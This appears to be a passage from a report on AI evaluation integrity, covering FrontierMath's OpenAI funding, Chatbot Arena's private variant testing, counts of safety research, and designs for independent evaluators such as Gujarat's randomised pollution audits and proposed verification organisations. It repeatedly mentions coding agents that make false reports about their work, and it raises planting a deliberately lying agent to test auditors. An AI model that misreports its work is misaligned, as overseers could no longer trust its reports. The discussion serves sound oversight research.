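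The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then revealed that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, while OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that not telling the mathematicians was a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

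Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch adds that it could have told the mathematicians that *an* AI company was sponsoring the work. This is compatible with Besiroglu's reply if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but it means Epoch could have warned all of the contributors and didn't.

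Epoch points out in its defence that good tests are expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. It also promised to disclose any future sponsorship and data access from the start.

The promise about training did not satisfy commenters on the forum. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can also use it to compare dozens of experimental models and keep whatever improves the score. Its competitors would get a score only when Epoch tested a finished model. One commenter doubted that this mattered much, because OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. That may be right about training, but it doesn't address the use of the test to compare experimental models.

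Epoch also began to prepare 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objects to this plan because he wanted o3 to face problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is reasonable, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to answer them. A set of 50 problems could also expose a greatly inflated score but not a modest advantage, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score anywhere from 13% to 37% on a set that small.

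Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's observation that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other, which could explain the difference from OpenAI's 25% without any cheating.

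That can't be the whole explanation if the larger set contained the smaller one. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems solved 45, which would be nearly 16% of the larger set even if it failed every added problem. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, said the public version was a different, smaller model, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for a model that it never released to customers.

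In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

If a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The percentages that Epoch and OpenAI had published were therefore unreliable, though comparisons between models were probably less affected because every model was graded against the same faulty answers. The errors could also help detect leaks. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the official solution, without reasoning that leads there, has probably seen the solution.

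The errors took about 18 months to surface, and secrecy must have contributed to the delay. Epoch had to hide the problems so that developers couldn't train on them, but this also hid the mistakes from nearly every mathematician who might have noticed them. OpenAI was one of the few outsiders who could have found them.

Epoch has since built a benchmark from unsolved problems, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. A computer can check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* warns that some of the problems probably have no solution, and it doesn't report percentage scores for them, so this benchmark can't replace the old one for tracking steady progress.

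### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key either. Visitors type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

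Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, Google had tested 10 in early 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. A provider could keep the scores of its private variants secret and publish only the best model.

When a provider keeps only the highest-scoring of several variants, its score is inflated even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If each score has a standard error of σ points, the best of 10 equal variants will on average score about 1.5σ too high, and the best of 50 about 2.2σ.

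The researchers tried it themselves with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena's organisers, replies that the identical copies had overlapping error margins, so the difference was ordinary noise. They are right, since the margins were about 20 points either way. But a provider can exploit such noise by submitting many variants, and here it was enough to pass four competitors.

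The two sides disagree much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, though elsewhere they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the rule above, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a σ of 5, while 100 points from 10 variants implies a σ of about 65. Luck alone can't plausibly produce a spread of 65 when the measured margins are 20, so the 100-point gain makes sense only if the variants really differ.

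If the variants do differ, choosing the best one may be reasonable. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and that any lucky advantage disappears as new votes arrive. But a variant can be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better at anything else, in which case new votes would keep its score high.

Something like this happened with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the publicly downloadable version to the Arena and released more than 2,000 contests for people to inspect.

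Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. The organisers accused the researchers of putting open models' share of the Arena's data at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the preprint gives 8.9% for *fully* open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights. The total, 38.6%, is close to the organisers' figure.

The researchers also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test called ArenaHard. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over to human voters. ArenaHard's rankings do agree closely with the Arena's, but they might not for a model trained specifically on this kind of question. The experiment suggests that the data is valuable, but it doesn't establish how many points the data would add on the Arena itself.

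The charge of preferential treatment is harder to settle. The organisers say that their policy has been public since March 2024, that every provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that they helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that their experiment included some of its private variants. Perhaps every provider had the same right to submit variants, but only the large companies knew how to use it.

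The organisers promised to state that right and to mark retired models. If a provider tested more than 10 variants at once, they would also label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. This deals with luck fairly well. They did not agree to publish every private score, which the researchers consider essential and which would show readers how many attempts a top score had taken.

NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The abstract on the conference's site attributes the 27 variants to "one provider", whereas the preprint named Meta. The researchers had posted the preprint in April, so the leaderboard organisers' reply and most of the useful argument appeared before the conference.

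### Checking a published score

Suppose a company announces that its new coding agent admits its failures 98% of the time, according to an independent benchmark. A reader can check several things about this claim without technical knowledge.

An evaluator should be free to publish a bad score, and someone other than the test's owner should be able to inspect the questions. Epoch was free to publish bad scores on FrontierMath, but it couldn't let mathematicians inspect the questions without OpenAI's permission.

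**What did the company see beforehand, and how many versions did it try?** Companies often leave out the number of versions. If a company tried 20 versions of an agent on a 200-task test, and each version admits 96% of its failures, the luckiest would score about 98%. The company could then announce that score accurately, even though the agent is no more honest than the other versions.

Researchers judging a paper have reason to check who funded it and when that funding was disclosed, and to check the same for its critics. If the funder is first named when the results are published, the people who helped build the test find out too late. Preprint servers keep old versions of papers, so anyone can look up when a funder's name first appeared.

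**Has anyone else got the same result?** An outside score for the released agent is more useful to a customer than the company's score for an earlier version. If the two scores differ, it makes sense to compare the model versions, tasks and computing time before suspecting dishonesty. If nobody outside the company can run the test, the 98% is only the company's claim, even if a conference has accepted the paper.

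## Checking which risks get studied and which do not

If a researcher never gets the money or access she needs to study false reports, her paper goes unwritten, and no other paper reveals that it is missing. To find such gaps, researchers sort thousands of existing papers and reports by topic, count them, and ask why some topics have so few.

### How much safety research there is

The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers three leading machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It uses a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, by title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

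An older count by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, gives a lower figure. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO used a much broader definition of safety, which would normally produce a larger share, but it counted English-language articles from everywhere, not just three conferences, and its data stop before the fastest growth. ETO also had to write its own definition because, as its *How we define AI safety* explains, the field has no accepted one. Both 2% and 8.3% are reasonable figures, but they measure slightly different things, and neither shows how much safety research would be enough.

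The conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 3 on biological risk. These counts are a decent guide to what earns academic credit, but a poor guide to how much testing goes on. SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute regularly test models for biological risk, but they mostly publish in reports and system cards, which the counts leave out.

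The same count also covered funders named in the papers' acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 papers and the next philanthropic funder in 10, but those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change these findings. One foundation may be able to decide whether Epoch AI can keep its staff, but it has much less influence over what appears at the big conferences.

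### What developers report about their models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It looks for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

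Each source got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic, depending on how much detail it gave. For example, if false reports by coding agents had been a topic, a source that didn't mention them would have scored 0, and one that said only "we test for false reports" would have scored 1. A source that gave just a figure, such as 4%, would have scored 2, and one that also properly explained the tasks and scoring would have scored 3.

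Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but the real difference is probably smaller. A developer's report gets a zero for every topic it omits. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, so a paper about bias almost certainly counts only towards the bias average. If it also got zeros for the other six topics, it would average only 3/7, or 0.43, even with full marks on bias. The scores also measure how fully a source described a test, not how good the test was.

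Comparing developers with one another, or with their own past, avoids most of this problem. These are the average scores of some developers' release reports:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
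| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Reuel and colleagues left out the joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute because those evaluations deal with other risks, such as biological weapons. So Anthropic's low score doesn't show that the company is careless about safety in general.

Reporting on the environment has become much rarer. The average quarterly score, weighted by the number of models, fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Some of this decline may be due to new companies entering the sample, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

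The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies stay silent about environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but people who work for developers have little reason to invent them.

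### Research on models in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how much researchers publish about what happens after people start using a model. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

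A language model classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. This research made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, but the companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk subjects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered those subjects.

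The combined figures hide some differences, which are easier to see as shares of each group's papers:

| Subject | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
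| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors at twice the rate universities did. This fits what interviewees told Reuel and colleagues, since customers notice these faults and may stop paying because of them. Companies wrote much less about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer.

Keyword searches are crude. The medical list contains "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about doctors and patients. The list for effects on behaviour includes "reward-hacking", which often has nothing to do with users. Many of the papers that matched are not about safety, including about three-quarters of those on medicine. The analysis also leaves out system cards and anything published after March 2025. The percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though they would probably still be small.

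### Topics that fall between two fields

Some risks may get little attention because they belong partly to AI safety and partly to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of papers in the two fields don't engage with the other field's debates. They also sorted the papers by subject. Only the ethics papers covered people who can't appeal an automated decision, or algorithms that manage workers. Only the safety papers covered collusion between AI agents, or models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they compute.

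The 95.4% figure is based on a language model's scores, one for engagement with the other field and one for combining the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves to check the model. Their initial agreement with it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check of the model's scores.

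Only 59 of the 3,536 papers with a readable full text really joined the two fields. Many of these were about whose values a model should learn. None dealt with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. A study of whether jailbreaks work better in Swahili than in English would interest both fields, since it concerns an attack and an unfair difference in protection. Based on these figures, such studies appear to be rare at best.

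*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped links in the literature and reached a similar result: 83.1% of them stayed inside one field. About half would if the fields were equally large and links formed at random. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection may depend on fairly few people.

### A simulated market for evaluation

Counting papers can show that a topic has few of them, but not what would happen if funders or evaluators behaved differently. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to study such changes with a simulation. Language models play six developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder, and make decisions once a month for 40 simulated months. Consumers and the media follow fixed rules. Each developer has a true level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety,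 and each benchmark weights these areas differently.

Dave and colleagues used a simulation to test whether benchmark scores reflect consumer satisfaction more closely when the questions are secret. They measured the gap between each score and the simulated consumers' satisfaction. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 and widened on three.

One of the three was a medical benchmark that gives most of its weight to knowledge. The simulation assumes that a private test's hidden questions give weight to a slightly different mix of abilities than the test's public description says. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.6 for knowledge, and the private version moves a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning. The model's overall score rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02, although the model is no better for doctors.

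A simulation like this can show that a result follows from stated assumptions and which of those assumptions matter. When simple rules replaced the language models, 12 of the 13 benchmarks changed in the same direction as before, so the result probably doesn't depend on quirks of the language models. The benchmarks that developers faced at the start did matter. When these included one on specialist knowledge, the medical gap never widened in the rule-based runs.

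The simulation can't show how often real private benchmarks mislead people, because Dave and colleagues chose the weights, the consumers' needs and the effect of secrecy. They describe the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. A language model playing a venture capitalist may also follow written descriptions of venture capitalists, which may not match how real ones behave.

The simulation is even less useful for studying gaps in research. Its funders give money to developers, not researchers, and its evaluator can test every developer's model every month, so nobody has to ask for a grant or for access. Dave and colleagues also ran a small comparison on evaluators' conflicts of interest, which is closer to the subject. The market became more concentrated under one kind of decision-maker and less concentrated under the other. Until someone explains that difference, the comparison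 is not evidence about real conflicts of interest.

### Four reasons for a gap

A risk with few papers is understudied only if it deserves more. Records of actual harm are one way to judge this, but an unreliable one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The database's editors rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. An automated monitor run by the OECD found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Neither count helps much in judging the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so a field that set its priorities by incident counts would neglect rare disasters.

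A topic that people agree deserves more work may still get little published research because funders don't want to pay for it, developers refuse access, researchers or their employers don't publish the results, or the question is hard. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. For example, more grants won't help researchers who can't get the data, and a legal right to data won't help them measure something nobody knows how to define.

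Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful case. Families have sued Character.AI over claims that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Yet Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. To find out why, one could follow proposed studies from the first application to publication:

published studies = proposals × share funded × share given data × share that reach an answer × share published

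Then one would do the same for a topic with plenty of papers, such as hallucinations. The numbers in this comparison are invented:

| Stage | Dependence on chatbots | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 40 | 40 |
| Funded | 20 | 20 |
| Given the necessary data | 4 | 16 |
| Reached a usable answer | 3 | 12 |
| Published | 2 | 8 |

Here the two topics differ only in access to data. On each topic, funders backed half the proposals, and three-quarters of the studies that got data produced an answer. If funders had instead backed only 4 of the 40 proposals on dependence and all 4 studies had got data, there would still be two published papers, but the remedy would be more funding rather than better access.

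Nobody has published figures on which risks get studied and which do not. To compile them, funders would have to release the topics of the proposals they reject, and developers would have to release the requests for data they refuse. Research registries list some studies that never appeared in print, but usually not a company's internal studies. These records would also miss people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so someone would have to ask researchers which projects they had dropped and why.

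Lack of data alone does not explain why so few papers study effects on behaviour. Companies hold the conversation logs and universities do not, yet both devoted about 0.4% of their papers to the topic. Companies may have done the research and kept it private, in which case their unpublished results and their refusal to give universities access would together explain the pattern. Or the topic may be hard for everyone to study. Heavy users of a chatbot may be lonely because of the chatbot, or may use it because they were already lonely. To tell which, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it more or less and follow them for months.

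Lack of access doesn't fully explain the gap at universities either, because they can ask volunteers to share their conversations. Funders' priorities probably matter as well. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a focus on existential risk, though Founders Pledge's grants for tests of manipulation show that safety funders don't entirely ignore effects on users. The cause of this particular gap is therefore uncertain.

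The decline in reporting on environmental impact is easier to explain. Meta and others had already measured this impact and published the results, so difficulty can't be the main reason. Developers can also afford to study their own electricity use and don't need anyone's permission to do so. The remaining explanation is that they are unwilling to measure the impact or to publish the results, which is also what the interviewees described.

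Outsiders often can't tell whether work was never done or just not published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights against theft, where 11 companies got zero. Some of the 11 may have excellent security but keep it private to avoid helping attackers, and a few hardly build models at all. A zero is therefore a good reason to ask a company what it does, but only weak evidence that it does nothing.

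Published output can also understate how much safety research a company does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger's count based on titles alone, found that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's posts. The blogger acknowledges that the company may be doing as much safety research as before while talking more about its products.

### Whether only companies can do the research

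Developers can reply that complaints about their dominance are misplaced, because often only they can do research on closed systems. The coverage figures support this argument for some topics and contradict it for others.

Outsiders can study bias, harmful content and unequal performance in closed models without the developer's help. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask a model the same question in different dialects and compare the answers. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties often do the most thorough work on these topics. Even if the contrast between 0.77 and 2.64 overstates the difference, the outside studies exist, and those published as papers had passed peer review. The figures leave out dangerous capabilities, which outsiders such as METR have tested in closed models, though usually with the developer's help.

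The reply is right for questions about where training data came from, what training cost, how much electricity it used, and who labelled the data under what conditions. An outsider can estimate some of this but can't establish it without the developer's records. Yet developers say very little about these subjects. Only 8% of their release reports (15 of 186) mentioned data and moderation labour. Sometimes even the developer lacks the facts. One interviewee complained that some companies that rent out computers won't disclose a data centre's postcode, which the developer needs to work out its environmental impact.

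So developers haven't published much of the research that only they can do. The reply gives good reason to ask them to disclose more, but little reason to let them choose the topics. It is strongest for research on a closed model's internals, where companies have published valuable work that nobody else could have done, such as the Dallas experiment.

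## Making evaluators less dependent on developers

Developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators, decide how much to show them, and usually provide any payment they receive. A law could give each of these powers to somebody else. Its drafters would have to decide who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who may see the full report, and who is liable if the evaluation is wrong. There is little evidence from AI on what works, but economists have run a large experiment on selection and payment in another industry.

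### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Audit firms needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

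Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules that lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
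- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules, to check how honest ordinary audits were. About 56% of the colleges' readings met the legal limits, against about 85% of the auditors'. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges', so the auditors were evidently inventing readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

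Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting better firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it risked little from an honest audit. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. The estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, though they had good reasons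 to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The changes probably also depend on one another, because a central fund does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra pay without reporting more accurately.

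### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over best. Suppose one in five evaluators would approve a model that deserves to fail. A developer with a randomly assigned evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. If the developer can sound out five evaluators before hiring, the chance that at least one of them is lenient is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that could not get the top rating for their securities from one credit-rating agency went to another.

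AI evaluators seem much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, judging by METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports, so the same rules probably wouldn't bring an 80% improvement. But the developers who invite METR today want a credible evaluator. If the law made evaluation compulsory, some developers would want only the cheapest acceptable certificate, as many of Gujarat's factories did, and new firms would probably appear to sell it to them.

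Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the factory example to apply to AI evaluation. A college could visit a factory with the same equipment and get a comparable number. Our researcher's count of false reports is nearly as easy to check, since a second team could rerun a random fifth of her tasks on the same saved version of the coding agent. But METR based its conclusion that Anthropic faced no serious bottleneck for 12 months on interviews and judgement, and a second team might have disagreed in good faith.

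This affects how large the penalties have to be. An evaluator who cares only about money will avoid a false report if

penalty > gain from the false report / (chance of a recheck × chance that it exposes the falsehood)

If 20% of reports are rechecked and a recheck always exposes a falsehood, the penalty for a false report must be more than 5 times the gain from it to deter it. If a recheck of an AI evaluation exposes only 30% of falsehoods, the penalty must be more than about 17 times the gain.

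If nobody can repeat an evaluator's measurement, someone could still test the evaluator by planting a fault and checking whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by the economist David Rahman, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar practice from forensic science, in which examiners don't know which of their cases are tests. For AI, this might mean training an agent to lie about its work in known circumstances and including it among the models sent to the evaluator. But the developer would have to help, and would know about the fault in advance.

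Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant. An honest evaluator might report that a coding agent misstates its results 4% of the time, but there is no agreed limit a regulator could use to decide whether to act.

### Assigning and paying evaluators

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose a payment system for IVOs that resembles Gujarat's experiment. One body would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, assign an evaluator to each job and pay it. A developer could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

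Evaluators would bid for the work with written plans that set out what they would test and what access they needed. A committee would first reject inadequate plans and then compare the costs of the rest. If it compared costs first, the cheapest plan might win by leaving out the difficult tests.

Evaluators would be paid whatever they found, at agreed stages such as when they delivered the evidence. They would get no bonus for accuracy, but regular reviews of their work would influence which jobs they got next. Leaving out the bonus is probably wise for AI, where accuracy is hard to score, though such a bonus seems to have helped in Gujarat.

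The fees would depend partly on each developer's size. Suppose three developers, with annual revenues of $60 billion, $39.5 billion and $500 million, each need an audit that costs $2 million. The smallest would pay $2 million if they split the total equally, but only $30,000 if they split it in proportion to revenue.

Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. The law requires those companies to fund it. The board is a good precedent for a compulsory fee but not for assigning evaluators, because the fee pays for inspections and companies still hire their own auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

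Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts, through a trust. The company put in $130 million to last six years and could not take the money back. A separate group of trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end. That protects individual members, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

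Having an outside body assign evaluators has drawbacks. An evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and staff may be less open with someone the company didn't invite. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. A term of about three years might suit AI, if neither side could end or extend it because of the findings.

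### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. Their working conditions are similar, but the authority behind their jobs is very different.

American bank examiners work for public supervisors, which can order a bank to change its practices. National banks pay fees to their main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but can't dismiss an examiner who criticises them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR as an evaluator and negotiated the terms with it, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. AI evaluators would be more like bank examiners if a public body appointed them and had the power to act on their reports.

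One advantage of METR's arrangement for the public is that METR has the right to publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. But finding a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

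### How deep an audit should go

A group led by Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). These levels are separate from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator may use.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Who should have it |
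|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; the best current practice | Frontier developers generally |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | The most advanced developers, soon |
| AAL-3 | More still, with fewer assumptions | Nobody yet, because the methods aren't ready |
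| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Nobody yet, for the same reason |

At the first level, an auditor might count the false reports made by the version of the coding agent that the company supplied. At the second, she might also read incident records and find out what managers knew when they released it. At the fourth, she could confirm that the company had not given her a specially prepared version.

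The scale would help readers compare audits, but it doesn't determine who pays for them, and a company could still hire a friendly firm for an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cool-off periods. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to fund audits.

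The two proposals differ on scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to one version of a system in one use, because the same model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They think current plans focus too much on catastrophes and developers, and too little on everyday harms and the organisations that use AI.

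A hospital that buys a coding agent needs to know how often the agent makes false reports on the hospital's own tasks, which an audit of the developer probably won't measure. But a hospital's audit wouldn't detect a rogue group of agents inside the developer. A law could require both audits, with the developer paying for one and perhaps the hospital contributing to the other, but someone other than the company paying should approve each audit's questions.

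### Who sees the report, and who is liable

In Gujarat the full audit report went to a regulator that could close the plant, which is probably why honest reports led to less pollution. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the developer and the body that licenses evaluators. A regulator or court would also get it if the developer had to correct something. Customers would see the findings about their own use, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits.

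If the developer refused to provide evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to decide, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. Apollo Research may need that option when evaluating OpenAI.

Liability is harder to assign. If evaluators had to pay for every disaster they failed to foresee, few would take the work. METR's $71 million in commitments, for example, would cover about 7% of a billion-dollar loss. But an evaluator that can never be liable has less reason to be careful. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, since it would apparently protect careless evaluators.

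Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. Kalkar and colleagues would make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense and take away the licences of those that repeatedly did poor work. Either rule gives an evaluator a reason to be thorough without making it liable for all harm caused by the systems it evaluates.

Developers should remain responsible for their products even after a favourable evaluation, because otherwise they would have a strong reason to want a lenient one. Connecticut's new pilot programme creates some of this incentive, because companies verified by an IVO can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

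### Capture and too few auditors

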